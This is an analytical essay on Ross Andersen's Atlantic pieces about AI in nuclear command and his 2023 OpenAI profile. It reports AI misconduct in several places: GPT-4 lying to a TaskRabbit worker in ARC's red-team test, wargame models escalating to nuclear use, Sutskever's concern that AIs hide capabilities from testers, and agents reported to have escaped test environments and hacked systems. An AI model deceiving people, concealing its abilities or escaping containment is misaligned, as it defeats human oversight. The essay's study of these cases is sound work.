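Andersen began the nuclear essay with a war game devised in 2018 by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Its players over 115 games had included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. Players act as the American president's cabinet during a territorial war. The enemy is considering a nuclear first strike and has a new cyberweapon that may stop the president's orders from reaching his nuclear forces.

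Some players gave officers at the missile sites authority to launch. In many games, players who feared losing all contact wanted to automate the launch completely and let algorithms decide when to strike back. Schneider told Andersen she saw "wishful thinking" in this. She worried that leaders would use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms were.

Andersen acknowledged that the game is short and stressful, and that players seldom explained how the automation would work. They also had nothing at stake. The game is better evidence of what officials might want in a panic than of what they would build given years to think.

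The Soviet Union had years to build its retaliatory system, known as the dead hand. Its leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would leave them unable to retaliate. In Andersen's account, they would activate the system during a crisis. If a command centre outside Moscow then stopped hearing from the Kremlin, the system would check for blinding flashes and a surge of radioactivity above the city. If it detected them, it would launch all the remaining missiles at the United States. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on combat duty.

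This account leaves out the human role in the Soviet system. David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. In the one they built, a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. The precedent is therefore closer to the choice some of Schneider's players made to give authority to officers at the missile sites.

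In 2019 Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology and Adam Lowther of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute called for an American dead hand that used AI, arguing that a president might soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Andersen agreed that the time had shrunk. When the threat was Soviet bombers, radar stations in the Arctic gave the president an hour or more. Intercontinental missiles cut that to less than 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to the coast cut it to 15 or less. He thought hypersonic missiles might halve it again.

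The one real attraction of a dead hand is that a president who is sure the country will retaliate even if he is killed can wait to see whether a warning is genuine, while one who is unsure may feel he has to launch at once. But submarines already provide much of that assurance because, as Andersen noted, many of them would survive a first strike. Somebody alive would still need the authority to give the order, and a government can prepare for that by extending the line of succession or giving authority to more people.

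The proposal won little support. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) wrote that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said he knew of no stronger proponent of military AI than himself, but called nuclear command "the one area I pause".

### False alarms, advice and the flash war

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds over the American Midwest for missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided that it was a false alarm. Andersen put this down to a gut feeling, but Petrov later explained that he also did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the number the system had reported. A program that acted on the sensor reading alone would have treated the attack as real.

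Andersen warned that modern software can fail in stranger ways. He cited an experiment he dated to 2018, in which tiny changes to a picture of a panda led a neural network to label it a gibbon, but Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google had published that result in December 2014. They calculated the changes specifically to fool the network, so the example is more relevant to an enemy tampering with sensors than to an unusual cloud.

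Another of his examples better illustrates an innocent failure. Researchers trained an AI to play a game in which it collected keys to open treasure chests. When they changed the game to have more keys than chests, it hoarded keys it could not use and only sometimes tried to open a chest. Its goal had matched the intended one only under the conditions of its training. Andersen feared that a new weapon or defence might change the conditions of a nuclear standoff in the same way.

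An AI could also influence a launch without authority over it. Andersen imagined language models writing a running account of a crisis for the president. If they described more than the number and position of the missiles, they would start to interpret events, and he thought that even the account's "stylistic shadings" would sway the decision. An AI commanding conventional forces might escalate a battle so quickly that a frightened leader turned to nuclear weapons.

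Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, had warned of a "flash war", which would need automation on both sides. In Andersen's version, an American AI misreads the sounds of submarines in the South China Sea as preparation for a nuclear attack and gets ready to strike back. A Chinese AI detects this and prepares its own launchers, which the American AI takes as confirmation of an attack. After the first misreading, each machine reacts correctly to what the other is doing.

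Klare drew a comparison with a stock-market flash crash. In the crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. The exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

### A treaty that nobody could check

Andersen proposed a global agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control forever. If errors were to cause a nuclear war, he wrote, "let them be our errors". His model was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 and its successors, which cut the American and Russian arsenals to less than a quarter of their previous size. He admitted that his treaty would be very hard to verify, because developing AI requires no missile silos or enrichment plants. He hoped instead that it would establish a taboo before success in battle made AI tempting to use.

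That line would be a poor guide if machines made fewer errors than people. Rautenbach (2022) wrote in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that AI might prevent serious human mistakes in a crisis, but might also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". A better reason for refusing is that nobody could find out in time whether the machine was more reliable than people. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so developers could test a launch system only in simulations, and success in conventional battles would be little evidence of its reliability.

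AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that the danger is imaginary, because political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over such a decision or follow a machine's advice blindly. Schneider's games are some evidence against this, given who played them. But most officials do seem to agree that humans should make the decision. In a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating said that several former heads of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, were adamant about keeping a human in the loop. He added that this "isn't really the issue".

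He has a point, since AI can affect the decision much earlier. Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. If AI helped one country find another's submarines, for example, the second country would lose the assurance that lets it wait. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes how the speed of modern war, with its drone swarms and masses of intelligence data, may make the Pentagon dependent on AI whatever its policy is. Sam Altman feared that an AI could hack its way into nuclear command, which a ban on using AI there would not prevent.

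Researchers have tested how language models behave in such crises. Schneider co-wrote *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which five models ran simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them, though all-out attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw.

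Models in a game may behave differently from models that advise a real president, and these ones had nuclear strikes on their list of permitted moves. Even so, the results are awkward for anyone relying on the taboo against nuclear weapons, because the models used the weapons despite being trained on a great deal of human writing about the horror of nuclear war.

The nearest thing to Andersen's treaty so far is a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It includes no inspections, does not bind Russia and leaves countries free to use AI for warning and advice. AI Frontiers considers it an easy promise, because neither leader would have considered doing otherwise. Andersen argues for acting early for the same reason, since countries can agree on a rule most easily while none of them wants to break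 it.

A broader agreement would have to settle which uses of AI to forbid. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to plan operations, but also serious risks, some of them inherent in machine learning. Andersen's ban on all AI in command and control could rule out software that might make an accidental war less likely by predicting when a communications link will fail.

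The prospects for any new treaty have worsened since he wrote. Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Andersen's "The Nuclear Club Might Soon Double", in The Atlantic's August 2025 issue, considers whether South Korea, Japan and others might build their own nuclear weapons as American power recedes. In 2023 he had called deterrence a "three-body problem" because of China's growing arsenal. With more nuclear states, an agreement would have to include more governments, and more of them might want a dead hand.

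## The 2023 profile of Sam Altman and OpenAI

Andersen's long profile of Sam Altman and OpenAI describes Altman's fear that an AI might hack into nuclear weapons. The Atlantic published it in July 2023 as *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* and ran it in the September issue as *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*. Andersen interviewed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in San Francisco in April, then joined him in Seoul and Singapore in June, near the end of a world tour on which Altman met more than ten heads of state and government. His other sources at OpenAI's headquarters included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Greg Brockman, the president; Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; and several people who worked on safety.

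At their first meeting, Altman told Andersen that OpenAI had built a dangerous AI that it would never release. Altman would not say exactly what the AI did, so readers had no way to check the claim.

### From Amazon reviews to GPT-4

Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit. In Andersen's account, the first years went badly. OpenAI trained an AI that eventually beat the best players of the video game Dota 2, but its skill did not carry over to anything else. Brockman was so discouraged in 2017 that he took up weightlifting, to have something to show for the year.

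The breakthrough started with Alec Radford, a researcher who had trained a small neural network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. He found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Earlier networks had needed people to label reviews as positive or negative, but this one had learned the distinction by itself, presumably because a reviewer's mood helps to predict what comes next. Sutskever wondered how much more of the world a network would have to model if it had to predict every kind of text.

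Sutskever wanted to train a model on the whole internet, which would have taken years with the designs of early 2017. That June, researchers at Google published the transformer, which trains much faster because it takes in large amounts of text in parallel. OpenAI trained the first GPT on more than 7,000 books and GPT-2 on more than 8 million web pages that Reddit users had voted for. GPT-2 surprised Sutskever by translating between languages, although nobody had given it paired sentences to learn from. A handful of people built those two models, while more than 100 worked on GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text.

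Training on that scale was expensive, so OpenAI added a for-profit arm, which by 2023 employed more than 99% of its staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion and then, reportedly, another $12 billion. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to projects that benefited humanity. Musk, who had left the board, compared the change to a rainforest charity becoming a lumber company.

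### Whether GPT-4 understands anything

Andersen presented the views of two prominent sceptics. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that language models would never reach real understanding on their own, however long they were trained. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called GPT-4 a "stochastic parrot", a mimic that picks up superficial correlations between symbols without knowing what they refer to. Altman answered that such critics, if pressed, have to admit that their own brains do nothing more.

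Andersen thought this was hard to judge without a complete theory of the brain, but evidence elsewhere in his article counts against it. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko found that the brain's language network predicts upcoming words, much as GPT-4 does. But people also use several other networks when they reason.

A better reply to Bender comes from Kenneth Li, a graduate student at Harvard, who trained a small model on written lists of moves from the board game Othello. He never gave it the rules or described the board. Midway through a game, he found a representation of the board and its pieces inside the model. Andersen doesn't mention that Li and his colleagues also edited this internal board. The model's predictions changed to fit the new position, so it was using the board to choose moves.

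That is more than superficial correlation. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and a full list of moves determines the position exactly, while writing about the real world is incomplete and often wrong. The experiment shows that a model can build a picture of the world its text describes, but it did not measure how good GPT-4's picture was.

### Testing GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had about 50 outside testers spend months trying to make it misbehave. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Andersen that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor at giving harmful advice, including how to make explosives at home. The testers could not try every dangerous question, so they worked by category. Dave Willner, who ran trust and safety, said that once a model could explain how to make one illegal drug, there was little point in testing it on another. OpenAI then used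 ratings from hundreds of people to steer the model towards safer answers.

At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Elizabeth Barnes and her team told GPT-4 to gain power and become hard to shut down, and prompted it tens of thousands of times over seven months. In Andersen's most unsettling example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

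OpenAI had described the exchange in GPT-4's system card, its safety report on the model. Joseph Cox reported in Vice that the description ends with the worker supplying the answer. *The TaskRabbit example*, which ARC published later, gives a much fuller record. The prompt was to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and it included a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it. The worker opened the account without asking who his client was.

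Then GPT-4 tried to log in and got another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to a second copy of itself. The researcher deleted that plan and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and asked his question when the next one came. By the time GPT-4 tried to enter his second answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher stopped the test.

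The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell drew attention in 2023 to how much the researchers had helped, a criticism that the Substack essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* takes further. It weakens the story as evidence that GPT-4 could plan, but less so as evidence that it would deceive. Nobody suggested the lie, although the false name in the prompt may have encouraged pretence. (The excuse was also close to the truth, since the prompt had told GPT-4 that it could not process images.)

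Agarwal thought such behaviour might be a precursor to a model hiding what it had done so that OpenAI would not shut it down. Such a model would be closer to Dewey's button-pressing AI, which treated humans as a threat. But GPT-4 wrote its reason for lying where the researcher could read it, so it was hiding nothing from the people in charge. Barnes told Andersen that GPT-4 did not try to copy itself or take control of anything.

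### Sutskever and the promised computing power

By 2023 Sutskever was working mainly on alignment. He expected future AI to resemble an organisation more than a person, with many AIs doing science, engineering and manufacturing together. It would have as much power as 50 Apples or Googles. He worried that its makers would not be able to make its goals last. They could train it for a while, but then, like an 18-year-old leaving for college, it would go out into the world with whatever it had understood or misunderstood. It might also understand its instructions perfectly and prefer to do something else. An AI that noticed people were testing it might hide what it could do until it was stronger.

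Sutskever admitted that nobody knew how to give an AI a value it would keep for as long as it existed. Part of his plan was to build an AI that could help with the research. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work, over four years. The pledge was for a fixed amount, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the total.

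Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had failed to give the alignment team even the computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the former FHI researcher who led the team with him, left in May 2024. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike said publicly that OpenAI had not given the team enough resources. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four years of work.

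### What Altman expected

Altman had no regrets about releasing ChatGPT. He said OpenAI could have worked in private for another five years, but then the public would have had no time to prepare. The release also sped up AI development elsewhere. Andersen reported that investors and large companies in the United States and China quickly put tens of billions of dollars into similar work. So although the release gave people an earlier warning, it may have left them less time before the next disruptive advance.

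Altman was blunter than most of his industry about work, saying that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." He expected better ones to replace them but could not say what they would be. He gave teaching as an example of a job for which people would always prefer a human, but Andersen found this hard to reconcile with Altman's enthusiasm for AI tutors.

Altman reasoned that if AI could do anything, time on the machines that run it would be the most valuable thing in the world, and the rich might buy it all. He suggested giving everyone on Earth one eight-billionth of the total each year, to use, sell or pool with others for something like cancer research. He called the idea speculative and "probably bad". Mother Jones (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a more conventional remedy, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Unlike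 the fund, which would distribute only money, Altman's earlier scheme would also have given people some control over what AI does, and would have included people in countries with no AI industry.

When asked how likely human extinction was, Altman said he had no exact number, but that his estimate in per cent was "closer to the 0.5 than the 50". Taken literally, that could mean any figure up to about 25%. Even a 0.5% chance means an expected 40 million deaths in a population of eight billion. Altman worried most about an AI designing a pathogen that spreads undetected for weeks and kills half the people it infects.

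Altman thought a good long-term outcome would require an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Agarwal suggested licensing any cluster of chips large enough to train a leading model. Her proposal makes his more practical, because inspectors can find a huge data centre more easily than a piece of software. Neither proposal would help much once someone had copied a finished model to machines elsewhere.

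He also told Andersen that GPT-4 was more like a tool than a creature. It could look through an email thread or help make a reservation, but could not pursue a goal on its own for long. That has changed. In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI was opening its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that the agents can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative.

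Altman thought it might be wise to build agents deliberately while they were still weak, so that people could get used to them. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, agreed that researchers should study how AIs try to escape control before any could succeed. Researchers have since obtained some of this evidence by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. Finding this out early is useful, as Altman and Hinton argued, but the incidents also show that the tests themselves can do harm.

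Altman thought a scientific breakthrough would be the achievement that heralded AGI. Andersen asked whether a model trained only on works from before the nineteenth century could arrive at Darwin's theory of evolution. Altman believed it could and wanted to try it, though he thought it might require new ideas about how models create. In October 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

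If mathematics counts as science, this passes Altman's test and makes it harder to defend LeCun's view that language models are not a path to superintelligence. But LeCun was referring to language models "on their own", and developers now add a great deal of training in reasoning. Darwin's theory would be a different kind of test, because it needed evidence from the living world, whereas a computer can check a proof.

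Andersen also reported that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from around 2050 to around 2026. The forecast's accuracy depends on how AGI is defined, and OpenAI has been using the term less. TechRadar found that Altman's 2026 statement of the company's principles mentioned AGI only in passing.

### Who should steer

Andersen thought Altman was highly intelligent and seemed sincere, and he granted that others would be racing to build AGI if OpenAI were not. He still concluded that no person, company or group of Californian companies should steer AGI's development. He thought the public would need more protection than OpenAI's founding charter, which had "already proved flexible", and called for "a vigorous new politics" without saying what its demands should be.

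The charter soon failed a test. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The staff revolted, and Fortune (2023) reported that by the following Monday Sutskever had said he deeply regretted his part. Altman returned within a week. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out against the opposition of the company's employees and investors.

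In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the company. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, notes that a nonprofit board still controls the company, but says the board's new members are pressing harder for returns.

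Altman had told Andersen that he would not take OpenAI public, citing advice never to hand control to "cokeheads on Wall Street". By April 2026 OpenAI was preparing a share offering that might value it at about $1 trillion, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

Andersen noticed early that Altman's approach to regulation differed between the US and Europe. Altman had charmed the US Senate by inviting rules, which carried little risk because Congress rarely passes strict technology laws. In Europe, where a law was pending, reporters said that he threatened to leave. Altman told Andersen that he had only meant OpenAI would not operate there illegally, "perhaps a distinction without a difference". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that OpenAI later lobbied to weaken the European law and opposed a Californian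 safety bill, which the governor vetoed. The company also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

### Altman's candour

In May 2025 The Atlantic published a much harsher account by Karen Hao, adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. It drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Hao reported that before the firing Altman had seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to save time. Sutskever told three board members he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI".

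Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people for a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had found no single smoking gun. They described many smaller episodes, including one in which Altman allegedly misled board members and executives about safety-testing requirements. Some were trivial, such as Altman's claim to be a champion table-tennis player, which he said was probably a joke.

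One board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman combined a strong wish to please with an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" about deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former board member, thought instead that he could convince himself of whatever he was pitching. Farrow also leaned towards a less sinister reading. He and Marantz found that rivals were spreading damaging claims about Altman for which there was no evidence, which is a reason to treat criticism from inside the industry with some care.

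Altman talked to them about being a people-pleaser and said he had changed over time. After the article appeared and someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote that being "conflict-averse" had caused great pain for him and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he also admitted mishandling the dispute with the old board. He had called the article "incendiary" but withdrew the word. He wrote that no one should hold the "ring" of power over AGI, which is close to Andersen's own conclusion.

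Andersen recorded none of the mistrust of Altman, partly because Sutskever compiled his memos about him only in the autumn of 2023. A chief scientist is also unlikely to tell a visiting reporter that he doubts his boss. But there had been a public warning by early 2021, when several senior staff, including Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and founded a rival, Anthropic. The profile never mentions Anthropic, and the critics it quotes dispute what GPT-4 can do rather than how Altman runs the company.

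Access to Altman was not itself the problem, since he also gave Farrow and Marantz numerous interviews, as Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) notes. They also had internal documents, more than a year to work on the story, and many sources who had fallen out with him. David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, had only his interview with Altman in 2023, which he compared to "interviewing a cloud".

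Andersen's access gave him a record of what OpenAI's leaders said they believed before Altman's firing, in enough detail to check. It also showed him how much depended on one man's optimism. Andersen's case for public control holds even if Altman was entirely honest with him.

In May 2024, ten months after the profile, The Atlantic signed a deal that licensed its articles to OpenAI. Given the timing, the deal is unlikely to have influenced Andersen's reporting, but it gave the magazine a financial interest in a company it covers. Such conflicts are now common. The New Yorker's owner, Condé Nast, also has a deal with OpenAI, while the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The Atlantic published Hao's article a year after signing its deal.
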